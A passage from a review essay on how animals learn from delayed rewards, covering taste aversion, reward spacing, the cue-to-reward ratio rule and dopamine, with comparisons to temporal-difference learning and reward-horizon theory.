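Each rat made one choice in the maze and then learned the result, so the reward horizon was one maze decision in every row. The delay in seconds was also the same for all the rats in each experiment. Revusky's theory explains the differences, which neither measure does, because a rat can more easily mistake an event for the cause of the food if it happens in the maze or a similar box than if it happens in the home cage.

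In 1979, Lieberman, McIntosh and Thomas proposed another explanation, that lifting a rat out of the maze might have made its choice easier to remember. According to Edgar's thesis, the researchers picked rats up immediately after a choice and put some in their home cage and others back in the choice box of the maze. After 60 seconds they moved the rats to the start box, where those that had chosen correctly got food. Rats handled after the choice learned to choose the correct side. Lieberman and colleagues called this effect marking, and found that a brief light or noise could also produce it.

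Marking seems to act on the rat's memory rather than shorten the reward horizon. The handling follows right and wrong choices alike, so the rat can't learn from it which choice was correct. If the handling acted as an added reward, it would add the same amount to both choices and leave their ranking unchanged. The nearest equivalent in reinforcement learning is a stronger eligibility trace for the marked action, so that the later reward changes its estimated value more.

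Marking could explain some of Lett's success, because she also picked up her rats after they had chosen. It can't easily explain Barnes's results. His rats presumably all had to be carried to where they waited, yet those that waited in the start box learned nothing.

### Illness hours after a meal

The longest delays come from experiments on taste aversion, in which an animal learns to avoid a flavour that was followed by illness. Garcia and his colleagues gave rats sweet water and later injected them with a drug that made them sick (Garcia, 1981, *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe*). Delays of up to 30 minutes had little effect on how strongly the rats avoided the taste. Two journals rejected the paper because the finding was so unexpected.

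Smith and Roll (1967) let rats drink saccharin, then made them ill with X-rays after delays of up to 24 hours. The rats developed a strong aversion to saccharin at delays of up to six hours. A rat that makes one decision every two seconds would make 10,800 decisions in six hours. With a horizon that long, a learner that treated every decision as a possible cause of the illness would have almost no chance of identifying the drink as the cause after falling ill once.

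Rats link an outcome to some events more readily than to others. Garcia and Koelling (1966) gave rats saccharin-flavoured water, and a light flashed and a device clicked as the rats drank. Some rats were then made ill with X-rays, and others received a shock to the feet. Later, the rats that had been ill avoided only the flavour, and the rats that had been shocked avoided only the light and noise.

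For a rat that feels ill, the plausible causes are therefore mainly the flavours it has recently tasted. In six hours, it may make thousands of decisions but taste only one unusual drink. This suggests that the number of plausible causes during the delay matters more than the delay's length. It also supports Laud's view that prior knowledge makes learning efficient, though here the knowledge rules out causes instead of adding rewards.

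Kalat and Rozin (1973), in *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats*, offered a different explanation for why aversions weaken with delay. They argued that as the delay passes without harm, a rat gradually learns that the new taste is safe. In their experiments, rats that had drunk a solution only once resisted learning an aversion to it for at least three weeks. Drinking a solution twice before a single poisoning also reduced the aversion, which is hard to explain by fading memory of the taste alone.

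The two accounts differ on what the animal learns while it waits. In Revusky's theory, it connects the taste or the illness with something else, while in Kalat and Rozin's theory of learned safety, it treats the absence of illness as evidence that the taste is safe. Learned safety fits more easily into Laud's framework, because an early absence of bad consequences is a misleading reward signal of the kind that lengthens the reward horizon. Neither account requires delay to weaken learning directly.

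### People who expect a delay

Experiments on people show the influence of prior knowledge more directly. In *Temporal Contiguity and the Judgement of Causality by Human Subjects*, Shanks, Pearson and Dickinson (1989) asked people to press the space bar and judge the extent to which this caused a triangle on the screen to light up. People failed to recognise the connection when the triangle lit up more than about two seconds after the press.

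Buehner and May later argued that people had performed badly because they expected a computer to respond at once. In *Abolishing the Effect of Reinforcement Delay on Human Causal Learning* (2004), they asked people to judge whether pressing a button lit a bulb. Delay reduced the ratings when people thought the bulb was ordinary, but not when the instructions described an energy-saving bulb, which people knew might take time to light.

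The instructions changed which earlier presses people considered as possible causes, while the delay and the evidence stayed the same. A person who expects the bulb to light about four seconds after a press can ignore a press made one second before it lights, while a person who expects an instant response will count that press and dismiss the one made four seconds before. However, these experiments measured judgements about causes, and a learner may need more practice to turn such a judgement into a good policy.

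### Comparing delays fairly

The animal results are difficult to compare with Laud's theory because his horizon counts decisions, while most experimenters set delays in seconds. A rat does not make a fixed number of decisions per second, and what it does while waiting can affect what it learns. A delay also tends to bring other changes, including extra stimuli and a different distribution of rewards over time. In his review *Delayed Reinforcement of Operant Behavior*, Lattal (2010) first asks whether researchers can separate the effects of such changes from the effect of the time between response and reward.

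If a trial takes ten seconds and the reward is immediate, an animal can earn six rewards a minute. Adding a 30-second delay to each trial reduces this to 1.5. The animal will learn less per hour even if it learns just as much from each reward, and the spacing between rewards may also affect how much it learns from each one.

In one experiment, delaying some rewards even improved learning. Carlson and Wielkiewicz (1972), in *Delay of reinforcement in instrumental discrimination learning of rats*, taught 32 rats to press one lever when they heard one sound and another lever when they heard a second sound. Delaying the reward for every correct response, or for a random half of the correct responses to each sound, slowed learning. But rats did better when the reward was delayed for every correct response to one sound and none to the other.

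If the two sounds were equally common, this last group had as many delayed rewards as the group with random delays. Under Laud's definition, the task with random delays has the shorter horizon. A correct press in that task brings immediate food half the time and a wrong press never does, so average rewards rank the levers correctly at once and the horizon is 1. When every reward for one sound is late, the horizon for that sound is as long as the delay. The rats nevertheless learned better in the task with the longer horizon, possibly because each sound came to signal a different outcome, prompt or late food, which gave them an extra cue for choosing the lever.

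## Cue timing and the brain's learning signals

A rat that presses a lever for food partly controls how often the food arrives, which makes it hard to separate the delay before a reward from the time between rewards. In Pavlovian conditioning, a cue such as a tone comes before the food whatever the animal does, so the experimenter can set these two times independently. There is no action to judge, so the nearest counterpart to the reward horizon is the time from the start of the cue to the reward.

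### Learning across a gap

In delay conditioning, the cue stays on until the reward arrives. In trace conditioning, the cue ends earlier, leaving a gap before the reward. Psychologists long assumed that a fading trace of the cue in the animal's nervous system bridged this gap.

A longer gap between a cue and a reward usually makes an animal respond less to the cue, but the animal may have learned just as much. *Time and Associative Learning* (Balsam, Drew and Gallistel, 2010) describes rats that heard a six-second tone and got food either 6 or 18 seconds after it ended. The rats with the longer gap checked the food hopper much less during the tone. But both groups checked more often as the food became due, so they had evidently learned when to expect it.

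Animals can also learn a delay before they show any sign of it. Ohyama and Mauk (2001) gave rabbits a shock near the eye 700 milliseconds after a tone began, and stopped this training before the rabbits started to blink at the tone. They then shortened the delay to 200 milliseconds and trained the rabbits until they blinked reliably. When they later played a longer tone, the rabbits blinked at both 200 and 700 milliseconds. In Kaplan (1984), animals moved away from a cue that signaled an unusually long wait for food. An experimenter who counts only anticipatory responses could mistake this avoidance for a failure to learn.

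### The ratio rule

In 1977 Gibbon and colleagues reported on 41 groups of pigeons for which a lit key signalled food. They counted how many pairings of light and food each bird needed before it pecked the key on three out of four consecutive trials. Birds with a longer delay before food needed more pairings when the interval between trials was always 48 seconds, but the number stayed about the same when the interval grew in proportion to the delay.

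Gibbon and Balsam (1981) combined these results with 11 other experiments. They found that the number of pairings depended on the ratio C/T, where C is the time between rewards and T is the time from the start of the cue to the reward. Gallistel and Gibbon (2000) explained this by proposing that an animal estimates how often rewards come with and without the cue, and responds once the ratio of the two rates is high enough.

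Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, give a formula for the number of rewards an animal needs before it responds:

n = k / (C/T − 1)

They estimated k at about 255 for rats and found that the same value fitted the pigeon data. The table applies the formula to several combinations of delay and spacing.

| Cue to reward | Between rewards | Ratio | Rewards needed | Total time |
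|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 50 s | 5 | 64 | 53 min |
| 20 s | 100 s | 5 | 64 | 106 min |
| 10 s | 100 s | 10 | 28 | 47 min |
| 20 s | 200 s | 10 | 28 | 94 min |
| 20 s | 50 s | 2.5 | 170 | 142 min |

A 10-second delay with rewards 50 seconds apart takes as many trials to learn as a 20-second delay with rewards 100 seconds apart. An animal can learn a 20-second delay in fewer trials than a 10-second one if the rewards are far enough apart. This is a problem for any theory that sets a fixed limit on the delay an animal can learn across. It also limits the analogy between conditioning and the reward horizon, because Laud's definition does not include how often the whole task repeats.

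Delay still slows learning under this rule. If the spacing between rewards stays the same and is much longer than the delay, doubling the delay roughly doubles the number of rewards needed. The total training time is n × C = kT · C/(C − T). As the rewards get further apart, this approaches kT, or about 43 minutes for a 10-second delay and 85 minutes for a 20-second one. Training time therefore grows in proportion to the delay, rather than exponentially as in the Horizon-Learn bound.

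### The argument from information

Balsam and colleagues explain the rule by how much a cue tells the animal about its wait for food. Suppose food arrives at random times, on average every C seconds, and a cue reduces the average remaining wait to T seconds. The reduction in uncertainty, in the units of information theory, is

ln C − ln T = ln(C/T)

This is ln 5, or about 2.3 bits, both for a 10-second delay with rewards 50 seconds apart and for a 20-second delay with rewards 100 seconds apart. Measuring time in minutes instead of seconds would change both terms by the same amount, leaving their difference unchanged.

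If food is equally likely with and without the cue, the ratio is 1 and the cue conveys no information. Rescorla found in 1968 that animals did not learn to respond to such a cue, even though it coincided with the outcome as often as it did for animals that learned.

The argument is better at explaining why the ratio matters than at explaining the formula. Raising the ratio from 5 to 10 increases the information by 43%, but under the formula, learning becomes 2.25 times as fast. The formula fits the data, but it doesn't follow from the amount of information alone.

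Balsam and colleagues also tested cues that meant no food. Their rats got food at random times during silent periods and never during a tone. When silence and tone each lasted 20 seconds, food came twice as often during silence as it did overall, a ratio of 2. Periods of 80 seconds each gave the same ratio, and the rats learned at a similar speed. An 80-second tone with 20 seconds of silence gave a ratio of 5, and the rats learned faster. With the 80-second tone, lengthening the silence from 20 to 80 seconds therefore slowed learning, even though each silent period contained more food. These results are hard to explain by how closely food followed the tone, because the tone never ended with food.

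### Exceptions to the rule

Experiments with rats and mice have been less consistent than those with pigeons. Kirkpatrick and Church varied the ratio between 1.5 and 12 and found no effect on how soon rats began to respond. Thrailkill and colleagues found no systematic effect either, and their rats responded much more to a 10-second cue than to a 60-second one with the same ratio.

Harris and Gallistel (2026), in *Information, certainty, and learning*, argue that earlier researchers had mixed up when an animal begins responding to a cue with how much it eventually responds. They trained 14 groups of rats with ratios from 1.5 to 300, using a light as the cue, and measured both. The ratio strongly predicted when responding began, with correlations between −0.84 and −0.92 depending on the criterion. Once they had accounted for the ratio, the time between rewards had no further effect. The final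 rate of responding depended instead on the delay, and was about 22 times the rate at which food arrived during the light. A criterion that requires a lot of responding will therefore show an effect of delay even if the ratio determines when learning first appears.

When Harris and Gallistel applied Kirkpatrick and Church's method to their own rats, the effect of the ratio was no longer statistically significant. This suggests the method was not sensitive enough to detect it.

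Their own results also departed from the rule, which predicts that a tenfold increase in the ratio makes learning about ten times as fast. Across all 14 groups, it made learning only four to five times as fast. The rats with the highest ratios learned more slowly than expected, possibly because they had not yet learned where the food appeared. In a separate experiment, rats took a median of 39 seconds to find their first pellet. That delay would cut a ratio of 300 to about 80 but would hardly change a ratio of 1.5.

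Other exceptions are harder to explain this way. *Cue duration determines response rate but not rate of acquisition* reports on mice that learned about cues lasting 10 and 40 seconds on average. The mice responded more to the shorter cue, as Harris and Gallistel would expect, but did not learn about it any sooner.

The rule also makes the unusual prediction that if half the rewards are left out at random, an animal should need the same number of rewards to learn, and so twice as many cues. Suppose a 30-second cue always brings food and food comes every 900 seconds, a ratio of 30. If the experimenter leaves out half the food, each reward corresponds to 60 seconds of cue and 1,800 seconds of total time, so the ratio is still 30. Gottlieb tested partial reward and concluded that his results generally favoured theories of association over theories in which animals accumulate time.

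### Fewer rewards, further apart

In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested much wider spacing between trials. Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone and got a drop of sugar water one second after it ended. The reward therefore always came 1.25 seconds after the tone began, and only the time between trials varied. Most groups trained for about an hour a day, but the group with an hour between trials trained for two hours.

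The researchers estimated when each mouse began to lick in anticipation of the sugar water. In some mice, they also measured the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the nucleus accumbens, a brain area involved in learning from reward. The total times in the table are rough estimates, calculated by multiplying the average number of trials by the average time between rewards.

| Time between trials | Trials per day | Trials before licking | Approximate total time | Trials before dopamine response to tone |
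|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 100 | 176 | 100 min | Not given |
| 60 s | 50 | 94 | 101 min | 36 |
| 300 s | 11 | 16.7 | 85 min | Not given |
| 600 s | 6 | 8.8 | 89 min | 3.6 |
| 3,600 s | 2 | 3.6 | 216 min | 2 |

When trials were 30 to 600 seconds apart, mice with ten times the spacing learned in about a tenth as many trials. Total training time did not differ significantly between the four groups in this range, so in an hour, mice learned about as much from six pairings of tone and sugar water as from 50. Mice with an hour between trials learned in the fewest trials, but they needed 3.6 on average instead of the 1.3 that the trend predicted.

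The pattern was similar when a tone predicted a shock. Mice whose shocks were spaced three times as far apart began to freeze at the tone after about a third as many pairings.

The slope resembles that of the ratio rule, but the mice needed many more trials than the earlier formula predicts. With trials 60 seconds apart, the ratio was about 51, so a k of 255 would predict five trials, whereas the mice took 94. The two sets of numbers may not be directly comparable, because the mice had no earlier experience of the apparatus and Burke and colleagues used a different test for when learning began. Still, the same constant clearly does not fit every procedure.

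Several things could explain why widely spaced trials were so effective, and Burke and colleagues tested four of them:

- **Fewer trials per day.** Mice that had six trials a day, 60 seconds apart, learned about as slowly per trial as those that had 50.
- **More time in the apparatus without reward.** Another group had six trials 60 seconds apart and then stayed for about 55 minutes. This did not speed up their learning significantly. (By contrast, rats in the experiment by Dickinson and colleagues learned better after time in the chamber without a lever, but that time came before each session.)
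- **Fewer sounds.** Mice with rewards 600 seconds apart heard another tone about once a minute, with no reward after it. They still learned in about nine trials.
- **Fewer rewards of any kind.** Two deliveries of chocolate milk between the sugar-water trials slowed learning only slightly, to 12 trials. If all rewards had counted equally, the mice should have needed about 27.

These experiments do not separate the effect of the time between rewards from that of the ratio, because the delay was always 1.25 seconds. To separate them, the researchers gave mice a tone every 60 seconds but followed it with sugar water only half the time. Under the ratio rule, these mice should need about 94 rewards, as many as mice that always got sugar water. If only the time between rewards matters, they should need about 44, because rewards were twice as far apart. They needed 45, so leaving out half of the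 rewards had no clear effect on how many tones the mice had to hear, although two of the ten mice never met the test for learned licking.

Another group of mice got sugar water after only one tone in ten. Their dopamine response to the tone appeared after a median of five rewards, close to the median of four in mice rewarded after every tone at 600-second intervals. Their licking appeared later, after a median of 16 rewards compared with eight in the other group, and stayed weaker.

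These results are strong evidence that the spacing of rewards affects how much a mouse learns from each one. They don't show how learning slows as the delay grows, because no mouse in these experiments waited longer than 1.25 seconds for a reward after the tone began. They also complicate comparisons between animals and algorithms. Theorists usually measure learning in samples or episodes and count each one equally, but ten rewards in ten minutes may teach a mouse no more than one reward in the same time.

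### Dopamine as a prediction error

The usual explanation of dopamine comes from temporal-difference learning. At each step the learner calculates a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a tone comes at unpredictable times and is always followed by a reward of 1, after a delay short enough to ignore discounting. At first the tone has no value, so the error is 0 at the tone and 1 at the reward. Once the tone has a value of 0.5, the error is 0.5 at each. When the tone has a value of 1, the error is 1 at the tone and 0 at the reward. If the reward then does not arrive, the error is −1.

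According to *Discounting of reward sequences*, early recordings in monkeys showed that the activity of dopamine neurons changed during learning in the same way as this error. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a more demanding test with several possible rewards in sequence. The neurons' responses closely matched the difference between the total future reward and what the monkey had expected.

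If V is the true value of each state, the prediction error is the task's own reward plus Laud's opportunity value. Dopamine could therefore give an animal something like a shaping reward as soon as a cue appears. But the cue's value has to be learned first, so this can't explain how the animal learns about the first cue before a delayed reward.

The brain also needs a way to connect the dopamine signal with what came before it. In 2014 Yagishita and colleagues found that dopamine strengthens recently active synapses, the connections between neurons, if it arrives within a few seconds. This is the biological equivalent of an eligibility trace. A few seconds is long enough for Burke and colleagues' tone, but not for the hours between a taste and illness. To learn across a longer delay, the animal would need intermediate cues whose values could pass back one step at a time, or some other form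 of memory.

Gallistel (2025) rejects the idea of a fading trace. In his account, animals store the intervals between events and compare rates, so they can link two events any distance apart if the relation in time is clear enough. Yagishita's result doesn't rule this out, because a limit on one kind of change at a synapse doesn't necessarily limit what the whole animal can learn.

### Looking back from the reward

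Jeong and colleagues proposed in 2022 that animals work backwards. When a reward arrives, the animal looks back for cues that usually come before it. Their model is called ANCCR, for adjusted net contingency for causal relations. It first learns how often the cue precedes the reward, p(cue | reward), and then uses Bayes' rule to find how often the reward follows the cue:

p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

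If a tone comes before every reward but sounds twice as often as rewards arrive, then p(cue | reward) is 1 and p(reward)/p(cue) is ½. The model's estimate is therefore that the tone leads to a reward half the time.

Burke and colleagues, some of whom helped propose the model, argue that it explains the effect of spacing. The model updates p(cue | reward) only when a reward arrives, but updates the overall rates of cues and rewards continuously. These estimates must cover the same period, or the calculation will mix old and new conditions. If rewards become ten times as rare, each one must therefore change p(cue | reward) ten times as much.

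The ANCCR model adjusts the length of its memory to how often events occur. Floeder and colleagues, in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, point out that an animal that forgets quickly will miss distant causes, while one that remembers too long will infer connections that don't exist.

Burke and colleagues compared how well the models fitted the data from their mice, using a score that rises with poor fit and extra parameters, so lower is better. Temporal-difference learning scored 445.5, an older model of conditioning 373.5, and ANCCR 347.2. In the ordinary temporal-difference model, the time between trials could acquire a value of its own, but learning still took more training time when trials were further apart.

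The researchers also tried a temporal-difference model whose learning rate rose with the time between rewards. It scored 352.7, much closer to ANCCR's score, and the comparison favours ANCCR by only about 16 to 1. They object that nothing in temporal-difference learning predicts this adjustment. That is a reasonable objection to the theory as an explanation, but the experiments still rule out its usual version more firmly than they rule out every possible version.

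A second test used the mice that got a reward after half the tones. In ordinary temporal-difference learning, once a tone has gained value, a missed reward should produce a negative error. Dopamine began to respond to the tone after an average of 25 missed rewards, but it began to dip at missed rewards only after 107. ANCCR predicts this order, because a missing reward is not a meaningful event until the animal has learned to expect one. Burke and colleagues accept that a temporal-difference model might do the same if it learned the timing of the reward only after linking the reward to the tone.

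### Replies from temporal-difference theorists

Defenders of temporal-difference learning have tested the rival model, ANCCR, by giving animals extra rewards. Unannounced rewards reduced both the animals' licking at the original cue and their dopamine response to it, but rewards announced by another cue changed neither. ANCCR could not account for this difference, but a temporal-difference model could if it had a suitable way of representing the time between trials. In that model, unannounced rewards make the time between trials more valuable, so the cue adds less to what the animal already expects. Neural networks trained by temporal-difference learning developed similar representations without having them built in.

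This reply tests how strongly an animal eventually responds to a cue, while Burke's experiments test how many rewards the animal needs to learn about the cue. Each side has a result that the other side's usual model does not reproduce.

*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* supports the theory with evidence from neurons. Dopamine release in part of the nucleus accumbens strengthened certain neurons' responses to stimuli that came just before it. The effect of those neurons on the dopamine neurons closely matched γV(now) − V(a moment ago). When the researchers stimulated those neurons steadily, the dopamine response settled below zero, and it settled lower when the stimulation was faster. The equation predicts this because a constant value V gives an error of −(1 − γ)V. With γ at 0.9, a value of 1 gives −0.1 and a value of 2 gives −0.2.

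This is good evidence that the brain can calculate such an error, but it does not explain why mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart.

The two sides also disagree about dopamine that rises steadily as a reward approaches. Balsam and colleagues expected temporal-difference models to produce such a ramp during an 80-second tone that meant no reward was available, but they found none. Floeder and colleagues trained mice to run down a virtual hallway for sugar water. Dopamine ramped up only when the time between trials was short. When that time was long, dopamine instead responded more strongly to the start of the hallway. The distance to the reward was the same in both cases, so any model of these signals must also account for time outside the trial.

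### Several time horizons at once

A temporal-difference learner usually has one discount factor, and therefore one discount horizon. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, modelled a learner composed of many smaller learners, each with its own discount factor. Together they discount rewards hyperbolically: as the delay grows, value falls steeply at first and then more slowly.

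A simple case shows why. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average value of a reward of 1 after t steps is

∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(t + 1)

A reward one step away is worth 0.5, and a reward 99 steps away is worth 0.01. With a single discount factor of 0.5, the nearer reward would also be worth 0.5, but the distant one only about 10⁻³⁰.

Recordings suggest that the brain has a similar range of horizons. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) compared three parts of the rat striatum, the region that includes the nucleus accumbens. Dopamine in the ventral part reflected past rewards over the longest period and discounted future rewards least. The horizon was shorter in the dorsomedial part and shortest in the dorsolateral part. *Multi-timescale Reinforcement Learning in the Brain* (2025) reported that individual dopamine neurons also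 differ in how far ahead they count rewards.

Several horizons could help an animal distinguish the size of a reward from its delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 five steps away has the same value as an immediate reward of 0.59. With γ at 0.5, the two values differ, because the distant reward is worth only 0.03 and the immediate one is still worth 0.59. The learner built by Samiei and colleagues keeps a separate table of values for each discount factor, so it could use the same difference.

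These are discount horizons, not reward horizons, and the recordings do not show that animals with a wider range of discount horizons learn faster. To test that, researchers would have to change the range and measure the effect on learning.
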